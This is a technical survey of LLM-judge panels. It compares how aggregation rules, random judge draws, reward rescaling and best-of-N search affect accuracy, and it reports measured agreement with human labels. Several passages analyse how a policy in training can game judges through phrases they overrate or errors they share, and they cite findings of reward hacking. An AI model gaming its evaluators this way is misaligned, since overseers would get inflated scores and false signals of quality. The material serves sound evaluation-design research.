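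For example, suppose a pass is worth 1, a bad answer satisfies none of five judges, and tailoring it to any one judge takes effort equivalent to 0.25. With one known judge, tailoring is worthwhile. If the judge is drawn at random, tailoring to one judge gives only a 20% chance of passing, which is worth less than the effort. Under a majority rule, tailoring the answer to three judges takes 0.75 and guarantees a pass, so gaming is worthwhile again. The random draw would also stop deterring gaming if the answer could be submitted ten times with no extra effort and a new draw each time, since the chance of passing at least once would be 89%. If tailoring took less than 0.2 per judge, even a single random draw wouldn't deter it.

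Geary and Gouk found the same dependence on cost in experiments with decision trees on three financial and housing datasets. When gaming had an intermediate cost, a random choice between two trees was up to 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree. When the cost was very low, both fell to chance level. Adding more trees helped little. They compared mixtures only with single trees, so their results don't show that a random draw beats a vote among the same trees. In model training, the cost of gaming is the score lost elsewhere plus any penalty for drift, and both may be very small for a stock phrase.

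### Secret panels

Keeping the judges' identities secret helps only as long as the policy can't learn from their verdicts. Geary and Gouk also tested a fixed classifier that applicants could not see. At first it did as well as the openly announced mixture or better, but applicants shared their results and learned to game it within 100 observations. Its accuracy then fell below the mixture's. The mixture kept its advantage because applicants who knew the probabilities still couldn't predict which classifier would be drawn. A policy in training receives far more than 100 scores, and it can adapt to a judge's preferences without knowing the judge's identity.

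Economists have studied a related argument for secrecy, that people who don't know how their work will be assessed have to do all of it well. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employer who secretly picks one of two pay formulas, each rewarding a different task more highly. Workers who dislike risk split their effort more evenly to guard against an unlucky draw. But if workers aren't risk-averse enough, the employer always does better with some openly announced contract. A policy trained on expected reward is risk-neutral by construction, so training gives it no incentive to hedge against the draw.

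### Rescaling rewards within a group

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one randomly drawn judge scores a whole group, this division puts all judges on the same scale. But if the panel averages its raw scores before this step, a judge with widely spread scores has more influence than one whose scores are close together.

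Suppose answer X contains judge A's favourite phrase and answer Y doesn't. A gives X 9 and Y 5, while each of the other four judges gives X 6 and Y 6.5. The mean is 6.6 for X and 6.2 for Y, so training on the mean favours X. In a group of two, however, the division makes the rewards the same size whether a judge's preference is strong or slight. A judge picked at random favours Y four times in five, so the average update favours Y, and the rescaling has turned the mean into something like a majority vote.

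The same effect can hide a serious fault. Suppose judge A gives X a 2 and Y an 8 because X cites an invented source. The other judges miss the problem and give X 7.1 and Y 7. The panel's mean strongly favours Y, but random draws with rescaling favour X.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows why the order of adding and rescaling rewards matters when a policy has several goals, such as correct answers and proper formatting. Suppose the program adds two pass/fail rewards before rescaling, and one of the two responses in a group meets neither goal. The other response then gets the same score whether it meets one goal or both. Rescaling each reward separately preserves the difference, and models trained this way did better on tool use, mathematics and programming. But the rewards measured different goals, so the experiments don't show which order is better for a panel of judges that all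 assess the same quality.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that when rewards are noisy and close together, the division turns tiny differences into large ones. Giving each answer in a group its own random judge adds noise, because judges differ in leniency.

According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO with pass/fail rewards maximises a quantity that always rises with the probability of passing. If each answer draws its own judge independently, this probability is the average pass rate across the panel. The best policy for a given question is therefore the same as if the reward were the share of judges who pass the answer.

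### Which errors a search can exploit

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) analyses what happens when a program searches for the answer with the highest panel score. It splits each judge's score into the answer's true quality, an offset that the judge applies to every answer to a question, and an error that varies between answers. If the same judges score every answer, the offset can't change which one gets the highest score, but the error can.

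Suppose three judges grade an answer and only judge A overrates it, by 3 points. The errors are (3, 0, 0), which equals (1, 1, 1) + (2, −1, −1). The first part raises the panel's mean by 1 point, and a search can exploit it. The entries of the second part sum to zero, so it produces disagreement but doesn't affect the mean.

To see how these parts behave across many answers, let C be the variance of the error that all judges share and U the variance of each judge's own error. If all these errors are independent of one another, then

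variance of the mean's error = C + U/J

expected disagreement = U × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. Suppose C is the variance of the error that all judges share, and U is the variance of each judge's independent error. If a panel of five judges has a C of 1 and a U of 0.1, the mean's error has a variance of 1.02 and disagreement is 0.08. If a second panel of five has a C of 0 and a U of 1, the variance is 0.2 and disagreement is 0.8. The judges on the second panel disagree ten times as much, but their mean has about a fifth of the error variance.

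Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share, because the same scores are compatible with different levels of true quality. If three judges all give a padded answer an 8, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and have gained 2 points from a shared preference for length. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation based on the judges' scores alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer.

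Reference scores from a stronger judge can also mislead, because any random error in them looks like an error that the whole panel shares. Two references with independent errors would solve this, but such references are hard to find. The two reference models that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics. On open-ended questions it was −0.21, so they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

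Afrin and Shihab also derive a guarantee for a search over K candidates. Suppose the judges' offsets average zero, the variance of the mean's error is at most v, and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Then the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, and its expected quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that amount. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates raises both limits by only 41%.

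The guarantee still holds when earlier scores influence later candidates, but only if the errors still average zero and stay within the same bounds given the search history so far. Training can break this condition, because a policy that has learned a phrase the judges overrate will produce mostly overrated answers. Afrin and Shihab say their result doesn't cover training in which this happens. They also tried to certify the size of the error on real mathematics answers without assuming normal-like errors. With 80 questions, the limits were too wide to be useful, and they estimate that useful limits would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

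### Best-of-100 selection

A simple example shows how much a panel can help with best-of-100 selection among independent answers. Answer quality, the error shared by all judges and each judge's own error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 respectively. The judges are equally accurate and equally lenient.

The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. With J judges, the selected answer's expected gain in quality over an average answer is therefore

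2.51 / √(1 + 0.5 + 0.5/J)

| Selection by | Rise in score | True gain | Due to shared error | Due to judges' own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Mean of five judges | 3.17 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Mean of infinitely many judges | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0 |
| A perfect judge | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 | 0 |

Five judges achieve about three quarters of the improvement possible with an infinite panel. Even an infinite panel falls well short of a perfect judge, because it keeps all of the shared error. The shared error in the selected answer's score increases slightly as the panel grows, because less independent error influences the choice. With five judges, the score overstates the selected answer's quality by 1.19 points, about half of Afrin and Shihab's guaranteed maximum of 2.35.

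Random assignment gives only 1.77 here, the same as one judge. It isn't equivalent to the mean in this case because picking the highest score doesn't average the scores.

The panel also uses five times as many judge calls. If one judge instead graded 500 candidates, the true gain would be 2.15, more than the panel of five achieves with 100. The score would also overstate quality by 2.15 points. The result depends on the normal distribution, under which more search always improves true quality.

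Real judges can score rare, bad answers so highly that sampling more candidates makes the selected answer worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) constructs an example with five possible answers whose true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The faulty judge gives its highest score to the rarest answer, whose true value is 0.1. As the number of candidates grows, the expected true value of the answer picked by best-of-N selection rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.1.

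Suppose that a panel consists of Wahi's faulty judge and four judges that score perfectly. The answer worth 0.9 has the highest mean score, so a large enough search finds it. If one judge, drawn at random for each question, grades all the candidates instead, the search finds the answer worth 0.9 80% of the time and the one worth 0.1 20% of the time, for an average value of 0.74. If all five judges share the fault, both methods select the answer worth 0.1.

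### How the aggregation rules compare

The choice of aggregation rule matters little when the judges' errors are normally distributed. With five judges in the best-of-100 example, selecting by the mean score gives a true gain of 1.98, selecting by the median about 1.96, and selecting by the lowest score about 1.9. The choice matters more when one judge makes a big mistake or several judges make the same one. In the table below, every answer deserves a 6 and the pass mark is 7, so every answer should fail. The penalised mean is the mean minus the standard deviation of the five scores.

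| Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Penalised mean | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.8 | 6 | 6 | 5.2 | Fail | Fail |
| 0, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4.8 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 | Fail | Fail |
| 9, 9, 9, 6, 6 | 7.8 | 9 | 6 | 6.3 | Pass | Fail |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Pass | Pass |

The median discards a single extreme score, whether too high or too low. But if three of five judges share an error, the median shifts by the full error, while the mean shifts by only three fifths of it. A policy can also inflate the median by combining tricks. If three phrases each raise a different judge's score, an answer with all three raises three scores and may raise the median. The median also discards the score of a judge that is alone in detecting a real fault.

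Taking the minimum of the judges' scores preserves a lone judge's objection and prevents one lenient judge from raising a bad answer's panel score. However, the harshest judge alone determines the result. If the scores are 6, 8, 8, 8 and 8, a phrase that raises the first judge's score by 2 points raises the minimum by 2 and the mean by only 0.4.

Requiring a unanimous pass has the same strengths and weaknesses for pass/fail verdicts. If five judges err independently and each passes a bad answer 20% of the time, all five pass it only 0.03% of the time. But if each fails a good answer 10% of the time, the unanimity rule rejects it 41% of the time, while a majority vote rejects it less than 1% of the time. A policy can learn little from a rule that rejects so many good answers.

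A penalty for disagreement lowers the score of an answer that only one judge overrates, but it also lowers the score of an answer that only one judge underrates. It has no effect on errors that every judge makes to the same degree. If the errors are normally distributed, with equal variances and equal correlations between judges, disagreement is statistically independent of the error in the mean score, so the penalty only adds noise. The penalty helps when high disagreement usually means that one judge has scored an answer much too high.

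Afrin and Shihab compared several rules on 120 school mathematics questions, with 32 candidate answers to each from a very small model. The judges were five reward models, models trained to predict human preferences. Selecting by the mean score found a correct answer to 12 questions. Using the minimum score, a disagreement penalty or weights based on the judges' error patterns found 13 each. CARE, the method by Zhao and colleagues, found 11, and the single model that had looked best beforehand found 9. A perfect selector would have found 44. The differences between the mean and the other rules could be due to chance. However, across all possible panels, using all five models was better than using one by 2.8 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 5.8.

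### When one judge fails badly

*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies judges that occasionally return a score unrelated to the answer. This can happen when a program can't read a judge's reply and records a zero, as it did for 33% of the smallest judge's replies on one benchmark. The paper proves that a single judge with such failures can move the panel's mean by any amount, regardless of the panel's size. Adding judges reduces the faulty judge's weight, but a more extreme score can offset this.

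The proof requires that scores have no upper or lower limit. On a scale from 1 to 10, a program can reject scores outside the scale, so one faulty judge in five can move the mean by at most 1.8 points. A shift of that size can still change which of two similar answers wins.

RoPoLL replaces the mean of the judges' scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. If each judge gives one number, this is the ordinary median, but the two can differ when judges rate several qualities at once. Suppose an answer deserves 2.5 out of 5 for both accuracy and clarity, and a faulty judge gives it 0 and 5. Both numbers are within the scale, but the pair is far from the other judges' pairs, so the geometric median gives it little weight.

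Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three judges on answers with reference scores and replaced some of their scores with artificial errors. When 30% of the scores became random extremes within the scale, the typical error on one benchmark was about 1.45 with the mean and 1.18 with RoPoLL. With no artificial errors, RoPoLL's typical error was at most 6.4% larger than the mean's. The mean did slightly better under ordinary random noise.

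In the most dramatic result, 40% of the scores took wild values outside the scale, and the typical error was 4,951 with the mean and 9.2 with RoPoLL. The human ratings ran only from 0 to 4, so even an error of 9.2 makes the panel's score useless. The geometric median is protected only while fewer than half of the judges are faulty, and at a 40% failure rate, at least two of the three judges fail on 35% of the answers.

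When most judges share a bias, the mean score shifts in proportion to the number of biased judges, while RoPoLL's score can shift by the full bias. The experiments added errors to each judge separately and used fixed answers, so they tested neither a shared bias nor a policy that learns to exploit such a bias.

### What larger panels can guarantee

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for training itself. It applies to the best possible policy under a penalty of strength λ for drifting from the original model. If a judge overrates one answer by e points and scores another correctly, training on the judge's scores instead of the true reward multiplies the first answer's probability relative to the second's by exp(e/λ).

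If λ is 0.5 and a single judge overrates an answer by 1 point, the factor is 7.4. If one judge in five makes this error and the policy trains on the panel's mean, the error is 0.2 points and the factor is 1.5. Training to the optimum on randomly drawn judges gives the same result, because the expected reward is the same. If all five judges make the error, the factor remains 7.4.

The theorem applies to n reward models drawn independently from the same source, with scores within fixed limits. As n grows, the true performance of a policy trained on the models' mean approaches that of a policy trained on the source's average reward. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models. The limit is the ideal policy if the source's average equals the true reward, but if the models share a bias, it is a policy trained on the biased reward.

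Independence and lack of bias are hard conditions for a panel of LLM judges to meet, as measured correlations between judges show. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that a policy trained on the average of four evaluators still ended up reward hacking. The theorem can also be too weak to help with a small panel. For scores between 0 and 1, its worst-case multiplier is 7.4 when λ is 1, but about five billion when λ is 0.1.

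Keeping the policy close to the original model also limits the damage from shared errors, at least if the allowed change is small. Wahi derives a bound using the KL divergence d, which measures how much the policy's answers have changed. If the panel's error always lies within a range of width M, training can increase the average overstatement by at most M√(d/2). When d is 0.02, this limit is a tenth of M. Best-of-100 selection can reach a divergence of about 3.6, where the limit exceeds M and so provides no protection.

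## Comparisons of panels with single judges against human labels

In 2024, when most evaluators used GPT-4 as their judge, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at Cohere proposed replacing it with a panel of three smaller models. They reported in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that the panel agreed with people better than GPT-4 did and cost about a seventh as much. Later comparisons with human labels are less favourable. Panels usually do better than their average member but often worse than their best one, so the result depends on which single judge the panel is compared with.

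### The 2024 panel of small models

Verga and colleagues tested a panel of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on six sets of questions. In five, each judge decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer, and the panel took the majority verdict. The sixth contained 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. For these, the judges rated each answer against a baseline answer on a five-point scale, and the panel took the mean because three judges often produced no clear majority.

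On three of the factual sets, the team measured agreement with human graders by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and a person agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
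| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Average of the three members | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Part of GPT-4's poor result came from its prompt. The team suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on its own knowledge in a matching exercise. An instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed almost three quarters of the gap to the panel. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse, so a prompt that works for one judge may not work for the whole panel.

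On the Chatbot Arena prompts, the panel's ranking of models had a rank correlation of 0.778 with the ranking from human votes. GPT-3.5, the best single judge, reached 0.730, and GPT-4 reached 0.667.

The cost claim compares three cheap models with one expensive one. Per million tokens, the whole panel cost $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30. The panel was seven to eight times cheaper, but any one of its members would have been cheaper still. The saving came from using small models, so it doesn't carry over to panels in general. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026), Rao and Callison-Burch ran three judges, all from their developers' fast, lower-priced ranges. By their figures, the three together cost about 1.3 times as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, which was the most accurate of the three on most test sets.

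### Which single judge the panel has to beat

The average judge's score is the expected score of a panel member picked at random. The best judge known in advance is the one an evaluator would choose from earlier evidence, such as results on another task. The best judge picked afterwards is the one that scores highest on the human labels used in the comparison.

The 2024 panel's advantage depends on which single judge it is compared with. The panel beat its average member on all three factual sets, by 0.021 to 0.027. It beat the best member picked afterwards by 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, but lost to it by 0.006 on HotpotQA. If the judge is chosen in advance, the result depends on the evidence used to choose it. Choosing GPT-4 for its reputation would have given worse results than the panel on all three sets. On HotpotQA, choosing Command R for its TriviaQA results would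 have given a score 0.052 below the panel's, while choosing Haiku for its Natural Questions results would have given one 0.006 above it.

A panel that averages numerical scores can't have a larger error than its members have on average. If two judges err by +2 and −1, their mean errs by 0.5, while their individual errors average 1.5 in size. If they err by +2 and +1, both figures are 1.5. The panel will therefore never do worse in a study that compares its averaged scores with the average judge, so only the size of the gain is informative.

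Majority votes have no such guarantee. Suppose three judges grade three answers and each judge is right about a different one. Their average accuracy is 33%, but the majority is wrong on all three.

Choosing the best single judge after seeing the scores biases the comparison against the panel, because that judge's score is partly luck. If four judges are each right 75% of the time and err independently, the best of them will score about 2.4 points too high on average on a test of 350 items. This bias is smaller if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. A panel that scores one or two points below the best judge may therefore be no less accurate.

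### Three judges compared with the average judge

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) compared ten models as judges of short sentences, with 501 rated for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. The reference was the mean rating from 10 or 15 people on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model used every combination of three prompt lengths and four rating scales, which made 120 judge designs. Bias here means the average difference between a design's ratings and the human ones, so errors in opposite directions cancel.

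The study formed every possible group of three designs under several rules and compared the groups' average bias with that of a single design.

| What differs within a group of three | Fall in bias, sentiment | Fall in bias, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 27.9% | 18.6% |
| Model, with prompt and scale free to vary | 37.0% | 34.6% |

The bias was small even with a single design, which was off by 0.07 points on average for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. The larger reductions bring these averages down to about 0.04 and 0.10.

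Adding a second judge produced the largest gain, and judges beyond the third added little. Simple averaging would produce this pattern. If the judges' biases were independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the average size of the panel's bias would shrink in proportion to 1/√J for J judges. The second judge would remove 29% of the original bias, the third another 13%, the fourth 8% and the fifth 5%. A panel of three would therefore remove 42%. Groups whose judges differed only in model achieved a much smaller reduction, as they would if the judges' biases were partly shared.

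Varying prompts and scales helped because some errors came from the scale and affected many models at once. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this is because judges treat zero as "neutral" rather than as the scale's midpoint. Mixing scales reduces this error, which remains when three models all use the −3 to 3 scale. Groups of one model with three different scales cut toxicity bias by 25.2%, but by only 4.6% when the study excluded the −3 to 3 scale. Much of the benefit of mixing scales for toxicity therefore came from limiting the effect of one bad scale, which an evaluator could also do by not using it.

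The groups couldn't have done worse than the baseline, because the baseline was the average judge. They would have done clearly worse than the best single design picked afterwards, since some single designs had a bias that rounds to zero in both tasks. A bias near zero is little evidence that those designs were good, because among 120 designs a few will have errors that happen to cancel. The typical error on an individual sentence was still 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity.

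Choosing a good judge in advance was also difficult. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ranked the ten models by agreement with people under each of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale. Five models came first at least once for sentiment, and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first under four combinations for toxicity and ninth under two others. An evaluator who picked it from one test could have ended up with one of the worst judges after changing the prompt or scale. A panel reduces that risk, even if it is never the best option.

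### Three judges compared with the best judge

Rao and Callison-Burch used the harder baseline, comparing their panel with the most accurate of four single judges. Three of these were the panel's members, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The fourth was Jev, a cheap classifier that returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. The panel graded answers against rubrics on nine test sets with human labels, taking the median score on graded criteria and the majority vote on yes-or-no ones.

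The panel was less accurate than the best of the four judges on eight test sets and level with it on the ninth. The gap was statistically significant on three sets, at 12.8 points on ELLIPSE (essays by English learners), 8.0 on HelpSteer2 (chatbot replies) and 2.8 on RiceChem (chemistry answers). The best judge was identified from the same items used in the comparison, so some of the smaller gaps may be luck, but the ELLIPSE gap is too large for that.

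The ELLIPSE results show how taking the median can discard the marks of a better judge. Human raters gave 36.3% of their marks in the top two of five levels, while no LLM judge gave more than 4.2% of its marks at those levels. Gemini matched the human mark about 30% of the time, and the other two judges about 15%. When two judges mark too harshly and the third less so, the median is one of the two harsher marks.

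The table recalculates the comparison with each baseline for the five test sets where the published figures allow it. Gemini is the baseline for the best judge known in advance. It was the best of the four judges on seven of the nine test sets, so an evaluator who had seen results on any eight would have chosen it for the ninth. The averages in the third column come from slightly different sets of items.

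| Accuracy (%) | Panel of three | Average member | Gemini | Best of four, picked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 78.2 | 77.7 | 76.1 | 81.0 |
| HealthBench | 77.4 | 75.5 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| ELLIPSE | 17.1 | 19.6 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| LFQA | 69.5 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 71.5 |

The panel beats its average member on three of these five sets and loses on two. Across all nine sets, it beats Gemini on two, ties on one and loses on six. It never beats the best judge picked in hindsight. Depending on the comparison chosen, the same verdicts could support a claim that panels help a little or that they do harm.

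No median panel was significantly more accurate than the best judge in any version of the test, including those that used more expensive models from the same developers or more reasoning per verdict. Adding Jev as a fourth member didn't help significantly either.

The judge that did best on earlier tests isn't always a better choice than a panel. In Afrin and Shihab's mathematics experiment, the model that had looked best beforehand did worse than the panel's mean. Choosing one judge works if it keeps its lead on the new task, as Gemini mostly did. Checking this requires some human labels from the new task.

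### A panel that grades law exams

In *LEXam*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) graded long answers to questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich with a panel of GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, taking the lowest of the three scores. This rule is meant to stop a judge from raising the score of an answer by its own model or a related one. It also limits the effect of leniency, and GPT-4o was the most generous of the four judges that the team examined in detail.

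Three legal experts each graded the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. The test compares the panel with each expert in turn, and whichever grade is closer to the mean of the other two experts' grades wins. If two experts give an answer 4 and 6, the third gives it 9 and the panel gives it 6, the panel wins because it is 1 point from the mean of 5 and the third expert is 4 points away. The panel won on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers in the three comparisons. The experts' grades differed by almost two points on average, so the panel had to beat a fairly noisy human grader.

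The test compares the panel with an individual expert, and some single models, including GPT-4o, also did better than the experts, so it doesn't show that the panel is better than GPT-4o alone. A clearer benefit is that Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, passed the test as a pair. Fan and colleagues found that among single judges, only proprietary models and very large reasoning models passed consistently. With the pair, other researchers can run the benchmark without depending on a company's paid model.

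Taking the lowest score works only if the judges are mostly too generous. On ELLIPSE, where every judge was too harsh, it would have made the panel even less accurate.

### Lenient judges and the minority veto

Judges can be so lenient that a majority vote helps very little. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students and then judge one another's feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, for example because it suggested a wrong correction or described code that wasn't there. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid.

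A judge like this looks accurate because invalid feedback is rare. A judge that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time, but it would rate every model's feedback as 100% valid. The real judges also tended to overestimate how much of a model's feedback was valid. For one model, the worst judge's estimate was off by 17.6 percentage points.

A majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four judges call it invalid, and it caught 30.9%. If each judge had caught 25% of the invalid feedback independently, the majority would have caught about 4% and the veto 48%. The veto caught less than that because the judges often missed the same faults, and 26% of the invalid feedback got past all 14.

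The veto accepted 95.5% of valid feedback and wrongly rejected the other 4.5%. Because valid feedback is so common, nearly two thirds of the veto's rejections would be mistakes. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, about 925 would be valid and 75 invalid. The veto would reject 42 of the valid pieces and 23 of the invalid ones, and accept the other 52 invalid pieces.

The veto is much better at estimating a model's overall quality, because wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers partly cancel out. In this example it accepts 935 pieces, close to the true 925. Across the six labelled models, its largest error was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the majority. Both figures are from after the team repaired verdicts that were unreadable or matched to the wrong feedback. Before the repairs, the majority's largest error was 14.8 points. The repairs hardly changed the veto's performance.

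One judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was better than the panel at catching faults. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. With 7.5% of the feedback invalid, the veto would be right about 91% of the time and Gemini about 82%. But if half were invalid, Gemini would be right 69% of the time and the veto 63%. The better choice depends on how often faults occur and how much harm a missed one does.

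The veto also isn't free of human labels, since choosing a threshold of four votes required them. Jain and colleagues found a better use for the labels, which was to correct each judge's pass rate. If a share g of a model's feedback is valid, a judge's expected pass rate is

g × (share of valid feedback accepted) + (1 − g) × (share of invalid feedback accepted)

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback. If it passes 94% of a model's feedback, the estimated share of valid feedback is about 90%. If it passes 95%, the estimate is about 95%. A correction based on one judge is therefore very sensitive to small changes in the pass rate. The method fits all 14 judges together and uses labelled feedback from other models to estimate the judges' error rates. With five labelled models, its largest error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. Without any labels, the figure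 was 15.8 points, worse than a plain majority vote.

### Judges with opposite biases

Because opposite biases cancel in an average, a well-chosen pair of judges could in principle do better than a larger panel. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation of position bias. In its method, each judge sees every pair of answers in both orders. If θ is the strength of the preference for answer A and β is the judge's bias towards the first position, the log-odds of choosing A over B are 2(θ + β) when A comes first and 2(θ − β) when it comes second. If these are 1.6 and 0.4, for example, θ is 0.5 and β is 0.3. The judges return only verdicts, not log-odds, so the method must estimate β from many comparisons.

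One simulated judge had no position bias, one favoured the first answer and one favoured the second. The table shows the error in recovering the biases built into the simulation.

| Judges | Error |
|---|---|
| Favours second | 0.0782 |
| Favours first + favours second | 0.0824 |
| All three | 0.0888 |
| Unbiased + favours second | 0.1102 |
| Unbiased + favours first | 0.1302 |
| Unbiased | 0.1309 |
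| Favours first | 0.1608 |

The pair with opposite biases had a lower error than the panel of three and the other two pairs. According to the paper's text, it also beat every single judge, but the judge that favoured the second answer had a slightly lower error alone. The pair's error was still a third lower than the average single judge's, and the best judge was picked only after the results were known. The error shows how well the method recovered biases, which is only an indirect measure of how often it chose the better answer.

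Finding real judges with opposite biases may be difficult. When Zhang, Meng and colleagues applied the method to comparisons of news summaries, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both favoured the second answer, Claude very strongly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also favoured it slightly, though its estimate was consistent with no bias. Averaging the three would have diluted Claude's bias but not cancelled it. Showing one judge the answers in both orders is a simpler remedy for position bias, so an opposing judge would be more useful against a preference for length or style.

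### Weighting judges by reliability

Giving every judge an equal vote wastes information if some are much better than others, as on ELLIPSE. An evaluator with human labels can give the better judges more weight. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this without labels for panels that compare pairs of answers.

Their method, BT-σ, extends the Bradley–Terry model, which is also a common way to rank chess players and chatbots. In that model, each answer i has a strength s_i, and the probability that answer i beats answer j is

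1 / (1 + exp(s_j − s_i))

Equal strengths give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. BT-σ adds a parameter for each judge that measures how well its verdicts separate stronger answers from weaker ones. It estimates the strengths and these parameters together from the comparisons alone, and gives less weight to verdicts from less discriminating judges.

On several benchmarks of generated text, BT-σ agreed with human judgments better than methods that average the judges. The weights also correlated strongly with how rarely each judge contradicted itself, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A. Some judges report a probability that A is better instead of just naming a winner. When these probabilities are inconsistent with one another, as they often were, *Who can we trust?* recommends a version of BT-σ that uses only the winners.

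A weighted panel that beats plain averaging may still not beat its best member. Estimating reliability without labels is also risky, because a judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself. If most of a panel judges by length, their verdicts will largely agree, and the method may give less weight to the one judge that assesses quality. A small set of human labels would reveal the problem if it included long, poor answers.

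## Measurements of how far judges share their errors

When nine LLM judges from seven developers labelled the same items, their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. Guneet Kohli of Apple estimated this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by measuring how often the judges were wrong on the same items. Other studies also find strongly correlated errors, but they differ on how much a better way of combining the votes can recover.

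### Condorcet's jury theorem

The hope that more judges give better verdicts goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority, and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority worse. For an odd number of voters k, the probability of a correct majority is the sum of

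C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)

over every j greater than k/2, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of k. With p at 0.675, one voter is right 67.5% of the time, a majority of three 75% and a majority of nine 87%.

Independence is a strong condition. It requires that, once the correct answer is known, one judge's mistake does not change the probability that another judge is also mistaken. Tempting wrong answers violate this condition. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are ordinary and each judge gets 80% of them right, while the other 20 are misleading and each judge gets only 20% of them right. Within each kind, the judges err independently. Each judge is then right 68% of the time overall. If errors were independent across all 100 questions, a majority of nine judges would be right 87% of the time. Here the majority is right only 79% of the time, and adding more judges cannot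 raise this above 80%, because a larger panel is more likely to get the misleading questions wrong.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. In the example, the judges are independent only if each kind of question is considered separately, but then they aren't competent on the misleading ones.

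### From correlation to effective votes

To measure dependence, a researcher can record a 1 for each item that a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right, then calculate the correlation φ between two judges' records. If the judges are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of items that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Two judges that are each wrong on 32.5% of items would both be wrong on 10.6% if their errors were independent. With an error correlation of 0.391, both are wrong on 19.1%.

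The effective number of votes translates the average correlation into a panel size. If k judges have equally variable errors with variance V and the same correlation φ between every pair, their average error has a variance of V × (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average error of n independent judges has a variance of V/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

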